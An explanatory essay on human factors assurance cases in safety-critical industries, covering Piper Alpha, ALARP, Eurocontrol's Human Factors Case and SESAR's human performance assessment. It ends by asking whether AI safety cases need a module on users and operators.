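# Human factors assurance cases, and whether AI safety cases need a module for users and operators

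## What is a human factors assurance case?

A human factors assurance case is a file, a report or a marked part of a larger safety document that argues, with evidence, that people can do the tasks a system's safety depends on. For example, a control room crew has to recognise a failing cooling system and shut the plant down, a nurse has to set an infusion pump to the right dose, and an air traffic controller has to see that two aircraft are converging. Even a well-engineered system is unsafe if people cannot do these tasks with the equipment, time and training they have. Authorities in air traffic management, nuclear power, oil and gas, chemicals, defence and medical devices all ask for some demonstration of this kind, under different names and in different documents.

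### Claim, argument and evidence

All these documents derive from the safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The UK Ministry of Defence wants the case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". The Military Aviation Authority, which regulates British military aircraft, repeats the phrase in its guidance, the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*. The use and setting matter as much as the system. For example, an aircraft that is safe on daytime training flights may need extra crew training before it is safe for refuelling in the air.

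A safety case has three parts: a claim to be proved, evidence, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. The evidence consists of test results, records, analyses and observations. People tend to neglect the argument. The Military Aviation Authority found that safety cases for military aircraft were too often just collections of evidence, with no argument linking the documents to the claim.

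The manual gives a worked example about people, in which the claim is that the aircrew are competent for a stated set of tasks. The argument is that they hold the right qualifications, have flown recently enough to keep their skills, and pass periodic assessments. Each reason becomes a smaller claim that needs its own evidence. For recent flying, the evidence includes the crew's logbooks. It also includes proof that supervisors check the logbooks every month, because an unchecked logbook is weak evidence, and that there are enough serviceable aircraft for everyone to get the hours.

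The example also has a gap, because qualifications are evidence about the person, not about whether the task is doable. A squadron could supply every item on the list and still not know whether a competent pilot can read a particular cockpit display at night, in turbulence, with the radio going.

A safety case is the whole body of argument and evidence, and it should grow from a project's first concept to the system's disposal. A safety case report is a summary of the case at a particular time, which a project team uses to justify passing a milestone such as entry into service, according to ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the Ministry of Defence's guidance for procurement teams.

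### Piper Alpha

Safety cases entered British nuclear regulation in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) links their wider spread to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough chemical plant explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha fire of 1988.

Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, exploded and burned on 6 July 1988, killing 167 men. Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry, and the energy secretary, John Wakeham, presented its findings to Parliament in November 1990. Wakeham said that the first explosion happened in the gas compression module, but that Cullen had found that the underlying causes were communication failures and weak management control (Hansard, 1990). Neither workers nor managers had adequate training for a major emergency. Far fewer people in the accommodation might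 have died if someone had told them to get out any way they could.

Cullen's main recommendation, out of 106, was that the company running an installation should write a safety case and submit it to the regulator. No new installation could start work until the regulator had accepted its case. Regulations requiring this came into force on 31 May 1993, according to an evaluation by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The company now had to prove that its own arrangements met safety goals, instead of waiting for an inspector to find a broken rule.

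Wakeham said the case had to cover the safety management system, the controls on major hazards, a temporary refuge, and the means of evacuation, escape and rescue. Several of these items depend heavily on people, but none is specifically about what people on the platform could reliably do, even though much of Cullen's criticism concerned that.

### As low as reasonably practicable

In Britain, the usual test for a safety case is whether the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), since no safety case proves that harm is impossible. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* takes the definition from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment. Whoever is responsible for the risk weighs it against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and may leave it as it is only if these would be grossly disproportionate to the risk.

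ALARP therefore favours safety. In an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a company adopts a measure when the benefits exceed the costs. Under ALARP it must adopt the measure unless the costs are grossly out of proportion to the benefits, so it may have to pay for measures whose costs exceed their estimated benefits. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1m is obviously disproportionate if it spares five employees bruised knees, and obviously proportionate if it prevents an explosion that could kill 150 people. Most real decisions fall between these extremes, and HSE offers no formula for them. Its inspectors mostly compare what a company does with recognised good practice.

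The same test applies to a clearer display or an extra person on the night shift. But it requires estimating how much the change would improve people's performance, which is hard to do from an engineering drawing.

### Why a technical argument can fail

Human factors is the discipline that fits tasks, equipment and organisation to what people can and cannot do. EUROCONTROL/FAA's *Human Performance in Air Traffic Management Safety* (2010), a white paper from a joint group of European and American air traffic bodies, contrasts it with recruitment and training, which fit the person to the job. Both are necessary. Even very able people perform badly when the equipment or procedures are poor.

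The white paper gives an example of this work. In 1999 analysts in Europe and the United States noticed a pattern of incidents in the first ten minutes after one controller took over a position from another. Specialists at a large UK centre watched and filmed handovers, then wrote a short checklist with the controllers. The average briefing grew from 25 to 41 seconds, while the time a new controller needed to settle in fell from up to ten minutes to at most four. The white paper mentions no comparison group, but the change is large and the checklist is a plausible cause.

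The incoming controllers lacked situation awareness in those minutes. A person has situation awareness when they perceive what is happening, understand it and can foresee what comes next. Controllers call this "the picture". Workload is how much of a person's capacity a task takes up. A controller may overlook two converging aircraft when workload is either too high or too low.

EUROCONTROL/FAA also work through a hypothetical airport that wants to land more aircraft per hour. Arrivals follow each other closely, on the assumption that each will leave the runway quickly. When an aircraft stops on the runway, ground radar detects it and its symbol on the controller's display turns from blue to red. At a busy moment, the controller is probably looking through binoculars at the next arrivals instead of at the display, and so would miss a warning that a safety assessor might well accept as adequate.

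An engineer's argument that stops at the red symbol leaves out the controller's response. The controller must notice the warning, grasp which aircraft it concerns, decide to send the next arrival around for another approach, and tell the pilots early enough for them to respond. To use invented numbers, suppose the radar detects 999 of every 1,000 stopped aircraft and the controller responds in time to nine of every ten warnings. Radar and controller together then fail about one time in ten, and even a perfect radar would barely change that. If an audible alarm and a flashing symbol cut the controller's failures tenfold, the combined failure rate drops to about one in ninety. The white paper uses a tenfold difference between design options as an illustration, not a measurement, and says it could justify the cost of the better alarm.

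Spotting the stopped aircraft and ordering the go-around is a critical task, meaning one that could cause serious harm, or fail to prevent it, if done wrongly or not done at all. If the airport's safety case includes the controller's response as a safeguard, its authors are taking credit for human action. They then need to provide evidence that controllers will respond in the way and at the speed described in the argument, under bad conditions as well as good ones.

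Part of that evidence concerns trust. When an alarm goes off too often for no reason, controllers stop believing it and may switch it off, so the white paper's example requires a false alarm rate below 0.001. Too much trust is also dangerous. A controller who no longer looks at the runway because the alarm has always worked will miss an aircraft that the radar fails to detect. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough checking or to miss what the automation does not flag. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability, so that people rely on the system when it is right and not when it is wrong.

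The example ends with a list of safety requirements. The alarm must direct the controller to the right aircraft within two seconds, refresher training must include aircraft that fail to leave the runway, and someone must monitor safety-related events through the first year of operation. In an ordinary design project, such requests compete with everything else for funding. Safety requirements are mandatory, which partly explains why human factors specialists want a place in the safety case.

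A safety analyst usually needs a number to judge whether a change is safe enough, but many human factors specialists dislike reducing fatigue, layout, expectation and motivation to a single probability of error, as EUROCONTROL/FAA acknowledge. Human reliability assessment is an attempt to bridge the two fields. It is a family of techniques for predicting errors and estimating how often they occur, using expert judgement where data are thin.

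When NATS, the British air traffic control company, moved Heathrow's controllers to a new tower in April 2007, it ran a process devoted to human error alongside a full system safety case. The process included task analysis, hazard analysis and a set of safety requirements. This analysis could not provide a robust argument that the controllers would perform acceptably in the new room, so a specialist observed teams in simulation, and then in the new tower as they shadowed live traffic without controlling it. The specialist saw no sign of trouble, and the move went ahead with little disruption. According to the white paper, the process found problems that a less focused effort would have missed. However, NATS had a member in the group that produced the paper, and the smooth opening does not show what would have happened without the extra work.

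### Four forms of argument about people

Arguments about people come in four forms, and the differences affect what a reader can conclude from them.

A project process is a series of steps for finding and addressing problems with human performance while the design can still change. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, uses such a process in its Human Factors Case, which Mellett and Nendick (2007) set out in five stages from fact finding to review. In defence procurement, specialists similarly turn what they learn about the future crew into requirements for the supplier. A completed process shows that competent people looked for problems, but it does not by itself show that the crew can do the job.

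A tree of claims starts with one broad claim about the people in a system and splits it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to test. SESAR, the European programme to modernise air traffic management, uses this structure, as does the aircrew example from British military aviation. The tree makes it easy to spot a claim with no evidence, but readers have to check the underlying reports to tell weak evidence from strong.

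Nuclear power relies on a regulator's review model. In the best-known one, reviewers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission work through a fixed set of topics, from task analysis to testing the finished control room with crews. The regulator decides in advance what a complete argument contains, so the applicant has less freedom to leave out an awkward subject.

Makers of medical devices compile a file of evidence from user tests. They watch representative nurses, patients or carers carry out the critical tasks with the device, then explain the errors they see. This is the most direct evidence of the four, and how well it applies to real use depends on how closely the participants and test room resemble the real users and setting.

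Offshore and chemical sites fit the scheme less well. Their staff identify the critical tasks, analyse how each could go wrong, and include the results in the safety case or safety report for the whole site. This most resembles a project process, but the plant often already exists, so the analysts have to start from how people work there now.

### The question about AI

Feakins and colleagues describe how developers of the most capable AI models have begun to write safety cases into their safety policies. The safety of those models may depend on people noticing a mistake, rejecting bad advice or stopping a model in time. Does an AI safety case therefore need a module on users and operators, a self-contained part with its own claims, assumptions and links to the rest of the case?

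A user is a person who uses an AI model's output for their own purpose, with or without training. An operator is a person who runs or supervises a system at work and is supposed to step in when something goes wrong. (In offshore law, "operator" instead means the company that runs an installation.) The deployer is the organisation that puts a system or model into a product, workplace or service. When a hospital installs a model that drafts replies to patients, the hospital is the deployer and the doctor who edits and sends a draft is a user. If the hospital also lets a model book appointments on its own, the clerk who watches the bookings and can halt them is an operator.

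## How does Eurocontrol's Human Factors Case work?

Eurocontrol wrote the Human Factors Case for managers of air traffic projects, who use it to find out how a new system could make controllers, engineers or other staff perform worse. A coordinator runs it from day to day under the project manager and brings in a human factors specialist when needed. The guidance is voluntary, and Eurocontrol issued it in 2004 and revised it in 2007 and 2011.

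### The three editions

*The Human Factors Case* (Shorrock, Woldring and Hughes, 2004) reports that managers of air traffic projects often left staffing and training until shortly before the promised opening date, which led to costly delays. It also mentions large projects that had problems with staffing or the legibility of displays after the safety case was approved. The first edition set out four stages, and the two later editions set out five.

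| Stage | 2004 | 2007 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fact finding and issue analysis | Fact finding | Fact finding and scoping |
| 2 | Human factors studies | Issues analysis | Benefits and issues |
| 3 | Monitoring arrangements for the system in operation | Action plan | Mitigation planning and clarification of benefits |
| 4 | Independent assessment | Implementation of actions | Human factors requirements and validation needs |
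| 5 | None | Independent review | Monitoring, management and control |

Mellett and Nendick (2007) kept the title for the second edition but made fact finding a separate stage. They also reduced the stage on monitoring after the system opens to an optional item in the final report, and removed a set of "ladders", tables that described poor, satisfactory and best practice for each design task. A safety argument could have used both. To reach "satisfactory" on keyboards and mice, for example, a project had to test them with a representative sample of staff in a realistic setting and resolve any performance problem. Best practice added measurements of errors and efficiency. Readers could see from a ladder how far a project had gone, whereas the later process relies more on the judgement of the coordinator and reviewer.

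*Support Material for Human Factors Case application* (Dusire, Patterson and Drogoul, 2011) reorganised the stages again so that the process would end in design requirements.

### The 2007 process, step by step

Suppose a control centre wants a tool that predicts, up to 20 minutes ahead, which aircraft will come too close to each other, and lists each pair on the controller's screen. The example and its numbers are made up, but Eurocontrol did apply the process to real tools of this kind.

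In fact finding, the coordinator reads the project's documents and interviews its team to establish what will change, for whom and how. Controllers currently search the radar picture for conflicts themselves, but with the tool they would start from its list. The tool works out where each aircraft is heading from the instructions entered in the computer, so controllers would also have to type in every instruction they radio to pilots.

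The coordinator then makes a first estimate of where the problems lie. The aid for this is the HF Pie, a circle with six slices:

- Working environment: the layout of the room, noise, lighting and air.
- Organisation and staffing: recruitment, rosters, supervision and fitness for duty.
- Training and development: what staff have to learn, and how trainers teach and test it.
- Procedures, roles and responsibilities: who does what, in normal work and in emergencies.
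- Teams and communication: how people cooperate, and the phrases and languages they use.
- Human in system: screens, input devices, alarms, and the division of work between person and machine.

Each slice of the pie gets a percentage based on how much attention it needs. For the conflict tool, "human in system" might get half and training a quarter. In 2004, recovery from failures had its own slice. Mellett and Nendick replaced it with the working environment and moved recovery to a sub-heading under "human in system", where a hurried group could miss it.

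If the pie shows enough cause for concern, the project goes on to issues analysis, normally in a workshop. The project manager, the coordinator, a facilitator, a human factors specialist and some of the staff who will work with the system must attend. The designer, a safety specialist, and specialists in training, staffing, operations and selection are recommended but not essential. The group has six to twelve members besides the four organisers, although an appendix carried over from 2004 limits it to ten people in all. The workshop takes about four days for a new system, preferably in two sessions to avoid tiring people, and two days for a small change. A project that cannot spare people for that long may interview them singly or in pairs, for two to three hours each, and then hold a one-day meeting to share the findings.

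The participants go through the pie, note every issue that applies to the project, and rate their concern about each one as high, medium or low. Then they ask what would happen if the project failed to deal with it. One of the sample questions is "What if the workload is too high despite the automation?" For the conflict tool, someone might ask what would happen if a controller turned an aircraft by radio and forgot to enter the instruction. The tool would keep predicting from the old route, so it could list a conflict that no longer exists or, worse, leave out a real one.

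The group uses a wheel of twelve impacts to trace the effect on people: acceptance, cognitive processes, comfort, error, fatigue, job satisfaction, motivation, situational awareness, skill change, stress, trust and workload. Typing in instructions adds to workload. After months of accurate lists, controllers may also trust the tool too much, look at the radar picture less and get out of practice at spotting conflicts. The group then records the effect on the wider system, here a threat to safety, and suggests mitigations, such as marking on the screen any aircraft that is not following its predicted path.

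The wheel is of limited help with this issue. The notes on trust only cover how to increase it, for instance by making automation reliable and familiar. Overreliance appears elsewhere, as "automation complacency", one of many factors listed under "human in system".

After the workshop, the coordinator and project manager rank the issues by criteria they choose. Mellett and Nendick provide sample definitions for three: the effort needed to resolve the issue, its effect on whether staff accept the system, and the delay to the opening date. A delay of more than five months counts as high, three months as medium and one month as low. None of the three criteria is about safety. Overreliance on the conflict tool, for example, could end in a collision, but it would rank low on acceptance and delay because controllers would presumably accept the tool gladly and the opening date would not move. A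 sensible manager would add a safety criterion but does not have to. The 2004 scoring took more account of safety. Shorrock and colleagues rated importance and urgency from one to three and added them, and they gave safety implications as a reason to rate an issue highly important.

In the action plan, the project manager and coordinator decide what to do about each issue, who will do it, when and at what cost. An action may be a known remedy, a study or a simulation. For the conflict tool, they might simulate busy periods in which the tool misses some real conflicts, and compare how many the controllers catch with and without the mark on the screen.

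Implementation means carrying out the plan, adding tasks if an issue persists, and writing up the findings and evidence in a Human Factors Case report. The evidence can be thin. In Mellett and Nendick's completed example, instructors have to teach a new system while still working with the old one, and might confuse the two. The project limits the time they spend on both and collects feedback. It then closes the issue based on reports from instructors and trainees, without testing whether instructors confuse the two systems.

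Finally, a human factors expert with no commercial or managerial tie to the project reviews the work. The reviewer samples the analyses, checks that the findings influenced the design, and judges whether the actions dealt with the issues. This is a substantive check on quality, but it produces a report of lessons and recommendations, and the reviewer has no stated power to delay the opening.

### Benefits, scores and requirements in 2011

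Dusire and colleagues treated the benefits of a change the same way as its problems. The main benefit of a conflict tool is earlier warning, which could let a controller handle more aircraft. At the start, the project team now records the gains and losses it expects in areas of performance such as safety, capacity and cost effectiveness.

Numerical scores replaced the ratings of high, medium and low. Experts score an issue's severity and likelihood from one to five each, assuming no mitigation, and add the two scores. In the running example, a forgotten instruction might get five for severity and three for likelihood, a total of eight. Experts also score benefits for size and likelihood.

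The totals are good enough for deciding what to look at first. But they are based on expert opinion, and adding the scores gives a disaster that almost never happens (five plus one) the same total as a nuisance that happens every day (one plus five).

A human factors specialist then reviews the list, asks for further studies where necessary and refines the mitigations, checking that none would undermine a benefit. For example, if the mark appeared beside every third aircraft, it would clutter the screen and slow the controller down.

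The most useful change for a safety argument is in Stage 4, where the team turns mitigations into requirements and hands them to the project manager. For the conflict tool, the requirement could be that the display marks an aircraft within ten seconds of it leaving the predicted path and keeps the mark until the controller enters the new path. A supplier can build to that requirement and a tester can check it, which would be hard to do with a note that controllers may trust the tool too much.

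The team also uses the benefits to identify validation needs, which are things it still has to prove. Here it would have to show that controllers with the tool can handle more traffic without losing track of it. The obvious test is a simulation, but that may make the tool look better than it is. Shorrock and colleagues had warned that controllers can often handle far more traffic in simulations than in real life, partly because they have fewer distractions.

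Stage 5 now runs alongside the other four, and Dusire and colleagues describe it as a potential link to the safety case. At the end of Stage 2, for example, the team reviews its list of issues and has to consider whether the safety case should cover any of them. The edition also fits the process to a European method for validating new air traffic concepts, which SESAR had adopted.

### Relation to the safety case

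Mellett and Nendick state that the Human Factors Case is not a quantitative measurement tool and is not "intended to be the HF element of a Safety Case", though using it may reveal issues that belong in one.

In 2004, Shorrock and colleagues wanted the Human Factors Case to improve performance in general, including comfort and efficiency, whereas a safety case gives a regulator confidence that a project controls its risks. In their table of the topics each document normally covers, both include workload, fatigue, and training and procedures, but only the Human Factors Case includes trust, the prediction of human error and the usability of screens. They put question marks after situation awareness and people's recovery from system failures, apparently because they were unsure how far safety cases dealt with these topics.

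This division can leave a gap, because trust and the prediction of error matter a great deal when a safety argument relies on what a controller does. If the safety case omits them and the Human Factors Case is not safety evidence, somebody has to transfer the findings to the safety case. Mellett and Nendick list issues for safety assessment among the outputs of the process, but none of their five stages includes a step for passing them on.

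A completed Human Factors Case is evidence that the project searched carefully for problems and had an outsider check its work. Like any project process, it doesn't show how reliably controllers will perform. In the running example, the safety case might depend on controllers catching at least nine in ten of the conflicts that the tool misses. The process could well lead to a simulation that measures how many they catch, but the 2007 edition has no rule for how many they must catch or how many controllers the project must test.

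### Experience of use

Eurocontrol launched the second edition at a workshop of 99 participants in Brussels in November 2007. *HF Case Workshop Report* (Mellett and Nendick, 2008) records what early adopters said about it.

Chris Brain described its use in FASTI, a programme to coordinate the introduction of controller tools across Europe, including tools that predict conflicts. Between August 2005 and April 2007 the process identified 66 issues. It led to good practice guidelines and a study of the mental work involved in using the tools. FASTI dealt with the tools in general, so each centre still had to work through the issues for its own equipment and staff. Brain thought the process gave the programme structure and an explicit focus on people. But we can't tell from his figure of 66 how many of the issues the engineers would have found anyway.

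The control centre at Maastricht used the process while replacing its flight data system. Its staff had considered the first edition in 2004 but put it aside because the forms were not ready. Their speaker, Herman Baret, said they started in December 2006, more than three years after signing the contract. He called the experience positive overall but said they had missed some of the benefits by starting late, and he advised others to do the fact finding before inviting suppliers to bid. The process had also led to a recommendation to study controllers' workload, which he thought might slow the project down.

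Baret wanted to keep the Human Factors Case separate from the safety case, because the first needs creativity and the second has to meet mandatory regulations. NATS, by contrast, had its own human factors framework, and its human factors specialists sat in the safety division, where part of their job was to provide evidence for the safety case. One of the working groups pointed out that with two processes, people might do the same work twice.

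Other participants asked for clearer criteria for ranking issues and for "what if" questions that bring out benefits as well as problems. Both requests match changes in the 2011 edition, for which Dusire and colleagues drew on feedback from people who had used the process. They name eight projects that had applied it, including the integration of unmanned aircraft, closer spacing of departures in a crosswind, and a new roster with night shifts. Project teams evidently found the process usable for changes to staffing as well as equipment. The list includes no results, so it does not show whether the process reduced controllers' mistakes.

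## How does SESAR turn human performance into claims to be proved?

Air traffic control companies, equipment makers and Airbus work together in SESAR, Europe's research programme on air traffic management. When its first development phase began in 2009, they had no common method for checking that controllers and pilots could work with what they were designing. Some partners had a human factors department, while others had no specialist. Between 2010 and 2014 they developed a shared method, the human performance assessment process. It built on Eurocontrol's Human Factors Case and added a standard set of claims for projects to prove (Biede and Pelchen-Medwed, 2017, *Effectiveness of the application of the Human Performance Assessment Process in SESAR*).

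SESAR rates each new concept by its maturity, from V1, where a team explores whether the idea is feasible, through V2 to V3, the last stage of research before industrial development. The process sets out what a team has to prove about people before its concept can move up a level.

### From a tree of claims to a simulation

The process has four steps. First, a human factors specialist reads the project's documents and agrees with its designers on what will change and for whom. Next, the specialist picks the claims the change affects, lists the likely issues and benefits, and writes an assessment plan with activities to test them, such as task analyses, workshops or simulations. The team then carries out the activities and uses the results to improve the concept. Finally, it writes an assessment report, which includes a judgement on whether the concept is ready for the next level. Throughout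 the project, the specialist also keeps a spreadsheet log of issues, proposed remedies and results.

The claims form a tree with four main branches:

- Human roles: people know what they are responsible for, their working methods are clear, and they can do their tasks in normal and abnormal conditions and when part of the system has failed.
- Human and system: the division of work between person and machine makes sense, and the equipment and its displays support the task.
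- Teams and communication: the make-up of the team, its division of tasks and the way its members communicate all support good performance.
- Transition: staff accept the change, and the project has worked out what it means for skills, staffing, recruitment and training.

One claim under "human and system" is that tasks are allocated appropriately between human and machine. One of its sub-claims is that people can switch between automatic and manual working promptly and accurately, whether by choice or because the automation has failed.

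To test that claim for a tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft, a project might use a real-time simulation, in which controllers handle realistic traffic as it unfolds. Observers and computers record how quickly and accurately the controllers take over, and the controllers describe the experience in interviews. Safety specialists then work out what any delay or mistake would have meant in real traffic. Good evidence would be a recording in which the tool fails at a busy moment and the controllers still find every conflict in time. The plan has to state what evidence each activity should produce, but the claim has no pass mark, so two projects could accept very different delays.

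Many project teams thought they had dealt with human performance once they had arranged to measure workload in a simulation, according to the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* (2015), written by the group that supported the process. The tree was a response to this problem. It includes a separate claim that a controller can take over from a failed tool, which a low workload score doesn't show.

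### A published assessment

The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 53B SPR-INTEROP/OSED for V3* (2023) includes a complete assessment report on tools that find conflicts and suggest how to resolve them. The main change was to improve prediction by having the ground computer combine better weather data with the planned path from each aircraft's navigation system. Controllers should then see fewer false conflicts and waste less time checking them.

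The assessors considered 23 of the lowest-level claims relevant. They left out the claim about training because they expected no change in training needs. Yet the assessment produced only one firm requirement, which was for "appropriate training", after controllers asked in debriefings for training on the new tools and procedures. The requirement doesn't specify how well controllers must understand the tools, so it would be hard to test whether a control centre had met it.

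Four groups of partners ran simulations in 2022.

| Simulation | Set-up | Main results for controllers |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | Nine licensed controllers worked traffic from the busiest day of 2019 plus 10%, without the new tool and with it. When they had the tool, none, 30% or 50% of aircraft sent their intended paths. | Workload fell and situation awareness improved |
| German | Separate scenarios tested the aircraft data, the weather data and the effect on the conflict tools | Controllers understood the reasons for the better predictions |
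| Polish | Controllers worked traffic based on 2022 flights, with and without simulated aircraft data | Situation awareness fell |
| Swiss | Controllers completed 11 measured runs in five days, with traffic at 2019 levels and at levels expected for 2035 | Workload fell and situation awareness stayed acceptable |

The controllers answered questionnaires, most of which covered workload and situation awareness. The assessors also used observation, debriefings and simulator recordings. They called the Bulgarian feedback a solid base for statistical significance, which seems too strong a claim for nine people. Some of the percentages are possible only with twelve replies, or a multiple of twelve, for each type of airspace, so some controllers must have answered more than once. Repeated answers from the same people add much less information than answers from new people.

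The Polish controllers were using a new system on an unstable simulator, which the assessors thought could partly explain the poor result. The controllers also said that they had too little training and that traffic was too heavy for them to study the new data while working. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the Polish simulation weak evidence either way.

The simulations were more convincing as a way to find design problems. One function let a controller clear a pilot to "descend when ready", on the assumption that the aircraft would follow the path it had sent. Controllers felt uncomfortable giving this clearance with another aircraft below, even though they knew the planned path was safe. They also worried that pilots would take it as permission to descend at any time. The assessors recommended better wording and a monitor to warn controllers if an aircraft's descent no longer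 matched the prediction. In the Bulgarian simulation, controllers handling arrivals found the suggested resolutions correct but sometimes unusable because they did not fit the planned landing order.

### What stayed open

At the end, 13 of the 23 issues and benefits were closed. The ten still open included all six on the division of tasks between controller and machine. No scenario directly tested whether controllers could switch to working manually. Observers in the Bulgarian simulation noticed that the controllers kept scanning for conflicts themselves instead of relying on the tool. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether they would still do so after a year of accurate predictions.

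In some runs the aircraft data disappeared altogether. The tool went back to its older method of prediction and warned the controllers, who coped well. None of the simulations tested corrupted data, which could be more dangerous because the tool might keep giving wrong predictions without a warning. For earlier versions of these tools, the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *SESAR Solution 10.02a SPR/INTEROP-OSED for V3* (2019) had listed the risks that a tool would miss a conflict without warning and that controllers would rely on the tool too much and stop checking its output.

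In 2023 the only issue listed under trust was that controllers might not trust the tools. But the assessors had to prove that trust was "appropriate", and the controllers' average rating of medium to high does not show whether their trust matched the tools' reliability. One recommendation that would help was to show controllers how accurate each conflict prediction is likely to be, which depends on the data the two aircraft can send.

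The assessors could close an issue when they had answered it sufficiently or when they saw no need for more work, so "closed" does not mean proved either. They closed the issue on shift patterns although the controllers' replies showed no clear trend. Lower workload in the Bulgarian and Swiss simulations was the only evidence for two separate claims about workload, yet the assessors closed one and left the other open.

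The report ends with a 14-question checklist on maturity. The assessors answered "yes" to 13 questions, including whether they had tested the tools with users in realistic conditions, "including abnormal and degraded conditions". In the comments beside that answer, they acknowledged that they had only partly tested degraded conditions. This is easy to find in the table of claims, but a manager who read only the checklist answers would miss it.

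The report names no reviewers from outside the project. Its internal reviewers came from Airbus and from the Bulgarian and Swiss air traffic companies, which had all helped run the simulations. Eurocontrol's 2007 process, by contrast, required a final reviewer with no commercial or managerial tie to the project under review.

### How widely did projects use the process?

Biede and Pelchen-Medwed tried to measure how effective the process had been in the first phase of SESAR, which ended in 2016. They knew of no earlier study that had systematically evaluated a human factors process in the design of complex systems. They evaluated the process as insiders, since Biede worked for Airbus and Pelchen-Medwed for Eurocontrol, and both organisations belonged to the group that supported it.

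They examined the plans, reports and logs that human factors specialists had written, along with a spreadsheet that tracked use of the process. They reviewed 32 "operational focus areas", each a set of related improvements such as remote control towers. Of these, 21 needed a human performance assessment. The other 11 involved purely technical changes or had covered human performance elsewhere.

Projects applied the process in 13 of the 21 areas and not in the other eight. Biede and Pelchen-Medwed give several reasons for this:

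- There were not enough suitable specialists.
- Project teams heard about the guidance too late.
- It was hard to bring an outsider into a project that was already under way.
- Operational or validation specialists did the human factors work themselves.
- In a few cases, technical problems had made the documents inaccessible.

The last two reasons mean that some of the eight areas may have had a reasonable assessment of another kind, so the figure slightly overstates the neglect. But some projects within the other 13 areas did no assessment. The support group estimated that the share of projects with a suitable process rose from about 10% near the start of the programme to nearly 80% by the end. The study's figure of 62% (13 out of 21) is a count of areas, whereas the support group's figures are estimates for projects.

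The support group attributed the increase to direct coaching and to programme reviews that projects could not pass without an assessment. Its members sometimes carried out the required assessments themselves. This is a practical answer to a shortage of specialists, but it adds to the uptake figures without showing that project teams had learned to do the work.

The 13 areas contained 24 separate assessments, because teams often assessed a single project or simulation instead of the whole concept. A human factors specialist was involved continuously in 84% of the assessments. A typical project had about six partners and two such specialists. Of the 22 assessments with enough information, 15 covered all four branches of the tree. The number of issues and benefits ranged from four to 278 among assessments that covered both aircraft and ground. The authors suggest that this variation partly reflects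 how thorough the specialists were and how much time they had.

Their main measure of success was how many of these issues, benefits and recommendations the teams had closed with sufficient evidence.

| Item and maturity level | Projects with data | Average share closed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues and benefits, V3 | 9 | 30% | 0–64% |
| Issues and benefits, V1–V2 | 6 | 20% | 0–90% |
| Recommendations, V3 | 4 | 24% | 0–53% |
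| Recommendations, V1–V2 | 5 | 0% | 0% |

Teams should have closed most issues by the end of V3, but on average they had closed fewer than a third. Biede and Pelchen-Medwed question whether the concepts were as mature as the projects declared. They think going ahead may still be acceptable, provided someone does a further assessment where the concept will be used. Without one, an air traffic company could introduce a concept its controllers don't fully accept, or leave unknown risks uncontrolled.

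The share of closed issues is a rough measure. A specialist who looks hard and finds 200 issues will probably close a smaller share than one who finds ten obvious ones. The share also gives every issue equal weight. The 2023 conflict tool assessment did well by this measure, with 57% closed, but the open issues included the switch to manual working and trust in the automation.

Few of the concepts had reached operation by the time of the study, so the authors had no data on how controllers performed with them in real traffic. They also had no comparison group of similar projects without the process, and they left out costs because the figures were unreliable. The study is therefore good evidence that many projects used the process, though unevenly, and that many known issues were unresolved when the research phase ended, but it doesn't show whether the process made the new tools safer. The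 authors conclude that projects had applied the process effectively "to the extent possible", but warn that teams might apply it just to show conformance, since nobody checked the content of the assessments against common criteria.

### From research to a working control room

The SESAR process applies to research projects. When an air traffic company puts a new tool into service, it has to follow EU law, chiefly Regulation (EU) 2017/373, with separate regulations for controllers' licences and ground equipment. Regulation 2017/373 requires the company to assess the safety of the change, including people and procedures as well as equipment, and to document an argument that the service will meet its safety criteria. It does not require the company to use SESAR's tree of claims. A claim that SESAR researchers leave open may therefore stay open unless the company addresses it in its own assessment.

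The Expert Group on the Human Dimension of the Single European Sky (EGHD, 2022) examined how human factors work fits into such changes. It reviewed the SESAR process, the three editions of the Human Factors Case, the binding EU rules and the research on what helps or hinders human factors work, and concluded that this work is essential to both safety and cost-efficiency in air traffic management. The group also used case studies of successful and less successful changes from its members' own careers. These show how projects can go wrong, but members chose them from changes they had seen, so they cannot show how often human factors work is beneficial.

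Assessing projects separately can also miss their combined effects. Two tools might each add a tolerable amount of work but together give a controller too much. SESAR therefore introduced the "human performance case", which combines the assessments of related projects. The programme issued initial guidance on it in 2012, but Biede and Pelchen-Medwed still described it as an attempt to be followed up in the second phase, SESAR 2020. SESAR 2020 also made the process part of its project management handbook.

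In the current phase, SESAR 3, the SESAR Joint Undertaking's handbook still has a section on human performance assessment, alongside separate sections on safety and security. The PEARL project helps combine the performance assessments of individual projects into an evaluation of the whole programme (CORDIS, *Performance Estimation, Assessment, Reporting and simuLation*).

### EASA's objectives for AI tools

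Some newer tools for controllers and pilots use machine learning, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has been working out how to approve them. It sorts AI into three levels. Level 1 assists a person, Level 2 cooperates or collaborates with one, and Level 3 is advanced automation, in which the person may be at a remote location or absent. EASA lists conflict detection and resolution among the uses of AI in air traffic management.

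EASA began with concept papers, which guide companies seeking approval for an AI system. By the time it published the second version of its AI roadmap, it had already applied the first two papers to certification projects through special conditions. The work is connected to SESAR through Pelchen-Medwed, who presented EASA's human factors work on AI at an agency event in August 2025.

In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace, they cover human factors, data, ethics and the assurance of the AI itself, but only for Levels 1 and 2. The framework is generic, but *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to write it into the rules for each area of aviation.

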